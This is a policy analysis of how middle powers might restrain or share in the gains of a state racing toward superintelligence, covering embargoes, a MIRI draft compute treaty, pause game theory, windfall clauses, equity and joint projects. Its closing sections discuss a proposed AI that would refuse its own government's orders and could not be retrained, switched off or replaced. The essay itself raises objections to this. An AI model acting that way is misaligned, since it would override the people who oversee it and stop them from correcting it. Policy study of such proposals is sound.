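If Burdette and Demelash are right, the leader may attack followers that try to catch up, so a coalition that develops its own AI to restrain a leader would need to protect its programme. One possible reason for such an attack is that a monopoly could give its owner both better weapons and a fear of losing its lead. By contrast, a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to attack based on a forecast, probably from a weaker position.

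Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give further reasons to doubt that states would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Even if they take it seriously, they may not be able to eliminate a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might take a similar risk if its rival's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous.

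The "triple risk" of the title is that a country racing towards superintelligence might lose to its rival, start a war or lose control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing, but could start if American leaders keep saying that it is. China might also hide its AI programme and speed it up if it thought the United States was preparing to sabotage the programme.

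Most middle powers could not make such a threat alone. Those with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but that threat is too extreme a response to a series of small advances. Coalition members would also be tempted to free ride, since the state that carried out an attack would bear most of the retaliation.

### What an agreed slowdown would limit

An agreement could limit both superpowers without requiring either to attack. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose one led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with methods like today's. They want to delay it until it is safe, possibly for decades.

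The draft measures training by the total number of calculations it uses:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Approval and monitoring required |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as much.

Groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips common in AI data centres, could operate only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10^15 useful calculations a second, they would reach the lower threshold in about a week but need two years to reach the upper one. A small hidden group of chips could therefore be used to break the monitoring rule quickly, but not to train a large model easily.

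Limits on computing power would not stop better algorithms from making models more capable. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a permitted training run in five years could match one that needs more than 200 times as much computing power today. The draft therefore also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Governments would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers, which seems much harder than counting chips. Rendall and colleagues expect algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

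Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would end the American technological lead and require both the United States and China to forgo useful AI and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. They also say that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

Other countries would have to join or at least be unable to build superintelligence themselves. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer could catch up in about two years. MIRI argues in response that a coalition does not need every country if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The draft agreement also provides for sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt a forbidden project, so an agreement intended to avoid attacks between the superpowers could still rely on threats against everyone else.

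Middle powers might also object that the United States and China would be the first members of the council governing the agreement, although others could join later. A middle power would have to trust both superpowers not to change the rules in their own favour.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

A state may reject such an agreement because it expects its rival to cheat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when pausing would be the better choice even then. In its model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that stays safe is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If either state loses control of superintelligence, both suffer harm of size C.

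A state with probability p of winning can expect

p × [s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C].

Here s is the chance that the state keeps control if it wins, and s′ is the same chance for its rival. The chance is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. One of the states still wins, so "pausing" means developing superintelligence more slowly and with complete safety.

Suppose the two are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and there is little uncertainty about the technology. A state that races while its rival pauses then raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Its expected results are:

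| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, C = 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Race, C = 1 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Pause, C = 2 | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Race, C = 2 | 0.45 | 0.13 |

If losing control is as bad as winning is good (C = 1), each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. If losing control is twice as bad, each prefers to pause as long as the other does. The pause can then hold without outside enforcement, but only if each state believes the other will keep to it.

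More generally, a state will pause if its rival does when

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)] × q − 1,

where s is 0.85 and q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. σ measures technological uncertainty, and is 0.1 in the examples here. A state will pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × [e^((1 − s)/σ) − 1] × q − 1.

With W = 1, these formulas give the following results for a leader and a follower:

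| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Mixed results | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: each does what the other does | C above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3: each does what the other does | C above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: the leader pauses and the follower races | C above 3.6 |

A large lead makes the leader more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway. The follower is less willing, because racing offers it a chance to overtake. Both are more willing to pause when the winner's advantage (W) is smaller. With equal states, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 halves the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable, from 1.6 to 0.8.

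In the model, a leader with an 88% chance of winning when both sides race has the same chance when both pause. The pause protects the follower from a loss of control over AI, but not from domination by a leader that keeps control. A follower worried about the leader's growth would also want an agreement to limit the leader's advantage.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly recognise the danger of losing control. They cite warnings from researchers, the creation of government safety institutes and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. These are signs of concern, but they don't show whether any government puts C above the level at which it would pause. Two of the paper's seven contributors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

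In the model, each state chooses only once, and the race ends when one of them succeeds. In a longer race, a state could pause at first and resume if it caught its rival cheating, so pausing would be less risky if cheating were easy to detect. Roussel and colleagues expect that a pause would be harder to sustain with more states.

### Voluntary pauses and talks between governments

Companies can also slow down without a treaty. In 2026, a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and a September essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supported a more measured pace of AI development. But if one American company voluntarily pauses, its competitors can continue, so the country's growth may hardly change.

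Even a pause by every American company would leave Chinese companies free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into such a pause. Chinese companies might take longer without American advances to copy, but the United States would still expect to lose its lead. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of falling behind.

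A voluntary pause can give researchers time to fix a safety problem, or can show that a company is willing to cooperate. It is more likely to last if each company pauses only if its rivals do, and if outsiders can check that they have paused. Governments would probably have to take part, because Chinese and American companies cannot inspect one another's data centres.

The American and Chinese governments began to build a channel for such cooperation in September 2026. They agreed to hold regular talks, with the next due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they also agreed to set up a way to alert each other to AI incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government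 called them an AI dialogue.

According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the talks to help the two countries prevent misunderstandings, share good practice for testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control. None of these goals would limit how fast either country develops AI.

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the meeting included this agreement. Trump also said that the United States opposed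 "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

At the start of December, the United States and China had a framework for talks but had announced no limits on computing power or research. They were still arguing about chips, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump and Xi expected to meet again at that month's G20 summit in Miami. The talks might eventually build enough trust for a mutual pause, but for now the United States is trying to slow China by restricting its access to chips rather than by agreeing to slow down together.

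### Timing, visibility and cohesion

The four strategies differ in how long they can work, what states need to observe and why members might leave:

| Strategy | How long the leverage lasts | What states need to observe | Why members might leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding inputs | Until the leader can replace its suppliers | Chip sales and smuggling | To regain sales or win better access |
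| Siding with the leader | Until the leader no longer needs support | Which side will win, and how it will treat its allies | To get better terms from its rival |
| Threatening attack | Until the leader can protect its AI programme | When its research becomes dangerous | To avoid retaliation |
| Agreed slowdown | Until superintelligence needs few chips | Chips, training and research | To gain a secret lead |

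Withholding inputs such as chips is probably the quickest way to slow a leader, because a government can refuse export licences without waiting for the leader to agree. A treaty would have to be negotiated, and inspectors would then have to find the leader's chips. If the United States grew 50 percentage points a year faster than everyone else, its share of world output would rise from a quarter to half in just over two years, which might be too little time to negotiate a treaty and put it into effect.

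Chips are easier to observe than algorithms or intentions, so both an embargo and a treaty can begin with them. A coalition preparing to attack must make the harder judgement of when a rival's research has become dangerous. A state that sides with a leader must predict how that leader will behave once nobody can restrain it, which no inspection can reveal.

An embargo needs only the suppliers that the leader cannot replace, so it may be easier to hold together than a worldwide agreement. But those suppliers bear most of the losses, and the other members would have to compensate them for the embargo to last. A treaty that includes the leader spreads the losses more widely and removes the leader's reason to bribe members to leave. But the leader must accept slower growth, which it may do only if it fears losing control of AI or expects the others to act against it.

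Some of these strategies can undermine one another. The draft treaty depends on tracking chips from a few factories, but an embargo encourages the leader to build its own. A threat of attack encourages it to hide or spread out its data centres, which makes its computing power harder to count. A coalition that wants a treaty later therefore has a reason to use embargoes and threats sparingly, and to offer to end them if the leader accepts inspections.

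## Sharing the fast grower's returns instead of restraining it

Instead of restraining the leader, other states could let it grow and ask for part of the proceeds. An embargo or an agreed slowdown reduces world growth, and an attack destroys resources, so sharing could leave both sides richer than restraint would. But the leader would have to hand over a great deal, and keep doing so after it had become strong enough to stop.

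### The size of the transfer

Suppose a leader produces 40 units a year and everyone else produces 60. Over the next year the leader grows by 50% and the others by 5%, so the leader then produces 60 and the others 63. To hold its share at 40% of the new total, the leader can keep only 49.2 units and must hand over the other 10.8, which is 18% of its output or 54% of its growth.

It has to do this every year, because the transfer leaves the growth gap as it was. The payment also grows with the economy, to about 70 units in the tenth year. As a fraction of total output at the start of the year, it equals

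s(1 − s)(g − h),

where s is the leader's share, g its growth rate and h the growth rate of the others.

If the leader grew only 2 points faster than the others, at 7% against 5%, the transfer would be about 1% of its output. The United States spent roughly that much each year on the Marshall Plan, which helped rebuild Western Europe after 1945, but a transfer of 18% has no such precedent. Most rich countries miss the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid.

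The table compares four outcomes after ten years, assuming that whatever the others receive grows at their own 5%:

| | Leader | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader grows freely and shares nothing | 2,307 | 98 | 2,404 |
| Others hold the leader to 5% growth | 65 | 98 | 163 |
| Leader pays enough to stay at 40% | 317 | 476 | 793 |
| Leader pays only enough to stay at or below half | 545 | 545 | 1,090 |

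Both sides do far better with sharing than with restraint. But sharing slows total growth, because each transfer moves resources from where they grow by 50% a year to where they grow by 5%. As a result, the total is only a third of what it would have been without transfers.

The others even end up richer if they let the leader rise to half, because it then pays less and the whole economy grows faster. But they lose their safety margin, since a leader at exactly half becomes predominant the first time it misses a payment. A leader at 40% rises only to 49% after one missed payment, which gives the others about a year to respond before a second takes it to 58%.

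The leader would have 317 units if it paid to stay at 40%, and 2,307 if it refused and nobody stopped it. If it cared only about its average result, it would agree to pay only if it thought the others had at least an 89% chance of holding it to 5% growth. A leader that doubts they could will offer much less. Sharing on this scale therefore depends on the same leverage over chips, or the same threat of attack, that restraint does.

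### Sharing technology instead of income

The leader could also give the others technology that makes them grow faster. This reduces the growth gap itself, so the leader has less to pay. If the leader still grows by 50%:

| Others' growth with shared technology | Transfer needed in the first year | As a share of the leader's output | Growth of each side after the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.8 | 18% | 23% |
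| 20% | 7.2 | 12% | 32% |
| 35% | 3.6 | 6% | 41% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 50% |

Sharing income and sharing technology also have different effects if the leader later stops. Followers that have received only income still grow at 5% on their own, so a leader growing at 40% passes half of total resources a little over a year after its last payment. Followers that have learned to use and improve the technology themselves keep their higher growth rate, but if they only rent it, the leader can switch it off.

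The leader gives up less by sharing technology than by making payments, but sharing technology is more dangerous. A rival can spend a payment on weapons, but if the technology lets it grow at 50% a year, it can build more weapons every year.

### Cash and windfall commitments

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish three ways to spread the gains from AI: sharing the inputs to AI development, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money. The best-known proposal for sharing money comes from O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*. AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The rate would rise with the company's profits, measured against world output:

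| Profits as a share of world output | Donated from that band |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes about $488 billion. That is an enormous donation but only 0.18% of world output, whereas the leader in the earlier example has to transfer almost 9%. Under the proposed rates, a single company would owe that share only if its profits reached about 24% of world output. Even then, some of the money would presumably go to people in its own country.

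A company might sign because the promise costs little while such profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at about $650 million for a company with a 1% chance of earning them. Discounting from 2060 at their 10% rate gives a figure closer to $1 billion, still small for a large technology company. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the profits might be better overall, but governments usually spend tax revenue at home, whereas the clause could send money abroad. They also worry that companies would use loopholes or refuse to pay.

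Such promises might make a race less intense. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states are more willing to pause when the winner gains less of an advantage over the loser, and sharing the winnings reduces that advantage. But cash payments share wealth and very little power, because recipients can buy only what is for sale, which may not include the leader's best AI or weapons.

### Equity for foreign states

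If the others own shares in the leader's companies instead of receiving cash, less growth is lost because the money stays where it grows fastest. In the ten-year example without transfers, the others would need to own about 58% of the leader's economy to hold 60% of the world's wealth. They would then have 1,443 units of wealth instead of the 476 they get from annual payments. But 96% of production would be in the leader's territory, under its laws and within reach of its police.

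Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that the companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) sell shares to investors worldwide. Rival governments could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. With different classes of share, anyone could share the profits, while only citizens of countries that accept safety rules could buy the shares with the most votes. Bostrom argues that this would include more people than a project owned by the American government, which would exclude nearly 96% of the world's population. People too poor to buy shares would depend on governments, charities or pension funds to invest for them.

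The American government could seize the companies once they become valuable enough. To guard against this, Bostrom suggests signing treaties that protect investors and putting data centres in several countries. Foreign governments could also hold keys to the American data centres, which would run only as long as enough of those governments kept sending a signal. He also expects rich and influential Americans who own shares to oppose a seizure, since they would lose from weaker property rights.

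Bostrom concedes that shares would not protect a country's strategic position if the United States refused to export its most advanced AI. He expects rivals such as China to keep their own AI programmes, perhaps with less urgency. Foreign shareholders would have some votes on what a company sells, but the American government could overrule them by law.

In 2026, the American debate about public ownership of AI was mainly about ownership by the American government. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* cites a July report in the Financial Times that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion. Fortune (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the government 50% ownership of AI companies. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, opposed it. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration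 as its latest investor* (2026) reports that other critics preferred a share of pre-tax income or a tax on AI use.

None of these plans would give foreign states anything directly. They could make sharing with those states harder, because a government that owns part of a company profits when the company dominates foreign markets. Quartz points out that allies might start to distrust American AI companies the way the United States distrusts Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment.

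### Guaranteed access to the best models

A follower with guaranteed access to the leader's models can use them to raise its own growth. Forethought's essay proposing to trade chips for access gives a reason this might be enough on its own. If several AI companies compete on price, most of the gains may go to the foreign businesses that use their models. Davidson thinks the United States would have to block this process to outgrow the world.

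Giving others access to an AI model shares some power as well as wealth, since the same model can help an army plan or a laboratory design weapons. Those in the lead therefore have reason to offer allies more than rivals, or to offer everyone a restricted version. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) addresses this tension between access and safety from the perspective of poorer countries, where billions of people risk missing out on AI's benefits.

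Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could use benefit sharing to coerce weaker ones. The more useful the access, the stronger the threat to end it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that access can also help the leader recruit partners for a safety agreement. But if access is all the agreement offers followers, the leader can change the terms by threatening to withdraw.

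### Jointly owned projects

The most ambitious proposals would have several states own and govern the leading AI project together. One early version, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), included a mechanism to divide the benefits equitably among its members. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) works out a more detailed plan modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built a satellite network during the Cold War. It would divide ownership as follows:

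| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Eight other founding members, all American allies | 15% |
| All countries that agree not to train frontier models of their own | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

The United States could settle most questions alone. But major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block such a decision. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder would have access to kill switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, so no country could run it alone.

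Of the four instruments, this one shares the most power, but mainly among allies. China could join later, though not as a founder. Half of the 10% for cooperating countries would be split equally, giving each about 0.03% if nearly every country qualified, and the other half would be divided according to population. The United States would own slightly more than half of the project. If the project outgrew everything else in the world, that stake would come close to making the United States predominant by treaty.

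Joint ownership does not prevent a rival project either. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by building its own network, Intersputnik. Bostrom adds that an international project would be slow to set up and hard to protect from spies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries without a leading AI programme start a joint project of their own, with Airbus as one precedent. That would make them less dependent on the leader but would not give them any of its returns.

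| Instrument | Shares wealth? | Shares power? | What the leader can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Yes | Very little | All future payments |
| Equity | Yes | Some votes | Companies and assets on its territory |
| Access to models | Yes | Some, while it lasts | The access itself |
| Joint project | Yes | Yes, mainly among founders | Whatever the shared controls fail to protect |

### Can a leader promise restraint?

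All four instruments face the commitment problem, since a leader that can afford to pay now may later be able to refuse safely. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince its adversaries of a more basic promise, that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. The purpose is to protect the United States itself by making a preventive attack less likely.

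One method is costly signalling, in which a state does something it would not do if its promise were false. Suppose dominating a rival is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. If the aggressive government would lose 30 in reputation by breaking a public promise, it still gains 70 by breaking it. Giving up 30 in advance does not reveal which government is which, because both want to avoid a preventive war and the aggressive one has more to gain from avoiding it.

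A leader that plans to stop sharing its returns once it is safe to do so has good reason to pay on time until then. Years of prompt payment would therefore make the others richer but give them little evidence about whether the payments would continue.

Patell and Guest think a deposit held by a third party is more promising, because the leader would lose it by breaking its commitment. For example, the United States might keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked an adversary, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The arrangement would also give the host income and some leverage.

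Every signal of this kind has two obstacles. The first is that the leader's power will grow, so a penalty that seems large today may not matter later. A deposit of 10 units is a quarter of what the leader in the earlier example starts with, but less than half of 1% of what it has after ten years of growth at 50% a year. Voters and foreign governments may also lose the ability to punish a broken promise.

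The leader's intentions may change as well. A new president may reject a predecessor's promises, as happened with the Iran nuclear deal, and a president who stays in office may become more aggressive once dominance is within reach. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more control over the use of force. But one past bill applied only to combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so a similar law might not cover an attack with AI weapons, which could involve no troops and end sooner.

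### Removing the option

A leader could also try to make itself unable to dominate others, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them even on government orders. If adversaries were sure the guarantee worked, a change of power or intentions would no longer matter.

Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably refuse to help with attacks. Adversaries would also have to check the systems they knew about and rule out secret ones. Even an AI that refused to plan an attack might invent something that people could use in one. The AI might also help build a successor without its limits, unless each generation passed them on to the next.

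A similar idea for weapons is the "active shield", which could fire only after an enemy had attacked. Such weapons would reassure others only if they made up a large part of the arsenal and neither side could fool them about whether an attack had happened. A simpler lock that stops a missile from entering another country's airspace would be harder to fool, because it only has to establish where the missile is.

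Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is hard if adversaries are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, but more feasible if they are unsure. Suppose an adversary would lose 100 if the United States dominated it and 20 in a preventive war that was certain to prevent that. It does better to wait if it thinks the chance of domination is below 20%. If it is sure that the United States will gain the advantage, the chance of abuse must therefore seem below 20% for it to wait. If it thinks there is only a 25% chance of the advantage, it does better to wait as long as it thinks the chance of abuse is below 80%.

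The promise may not have to last forever either, because adversaries might expect to catch up. This makes restraint more practical in the near future than it would be in the hardest case. But when a leader is visibly pulling away and the others most need reassurance, uncertainty about whether they will catch up helps least.

A promise not to destroy other states is also easier to keep than a promise to share with them. A government that doesn't want to conquer anyone gives up little by promising not to. In the earlier example, the fast grower gives away more than half of its growth every year, so even a government with no hostile intentions would be tempted to stop sharing.

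### AI that refuses to subjugate other states

Forethought proposes a strong version of such a guarantee in its essay on middle powers, as a fallback for countries that fail to keep up. These countries would use their remaining leverage to demand that the United States build superintelligence that refuses to help it crush them. The United States could still outgrow everyone, leaving other countries much weaker in relative terms, but their citizens could be very rich and live without American interference.

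The United States might accept because it would lose only an option it may not want. In return, other countries would have less reason to attack its data centres or withhold their cooperation. The essay recommends that they press for this early, since their leverage shrinks as the United States pulls ahead. Middle powers could start by asking to see the rules that govern AI systems in the American government and arguing that military AI should obey international law.

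The essay also raises serious objections. The guarantee would bind only if the United States could not retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it with a stronger one or destroy its data centres by force. That would mean giving AI lasting military and political power, which American leaders and voters might well consider insane. Other countries could not verify the guarantee just by checking the AI's training. They would also have to judge whether people and other AI systems could ever overpower it, which the essay compares to predicting the winner of a civil war.

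Patell and Guest raise a related safety concern. Developers need to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a guarantee that nobody can undo prevents this. The same technique could also make bad or malicious principles permanent.

Forethought expects that any real version would develop gradually, as governments handed more and more control to AI that respects other states, with no clear point at which people could no longer take that control back. Followers would therefore not know when they had become safe, and the leader would not know when it had given up control. The essay also mentions a version in which the AI would ensure that other countries kept equal access to frontier models. This would protect their growth as well as their sovereignty, but the leader would have to give up even more control.
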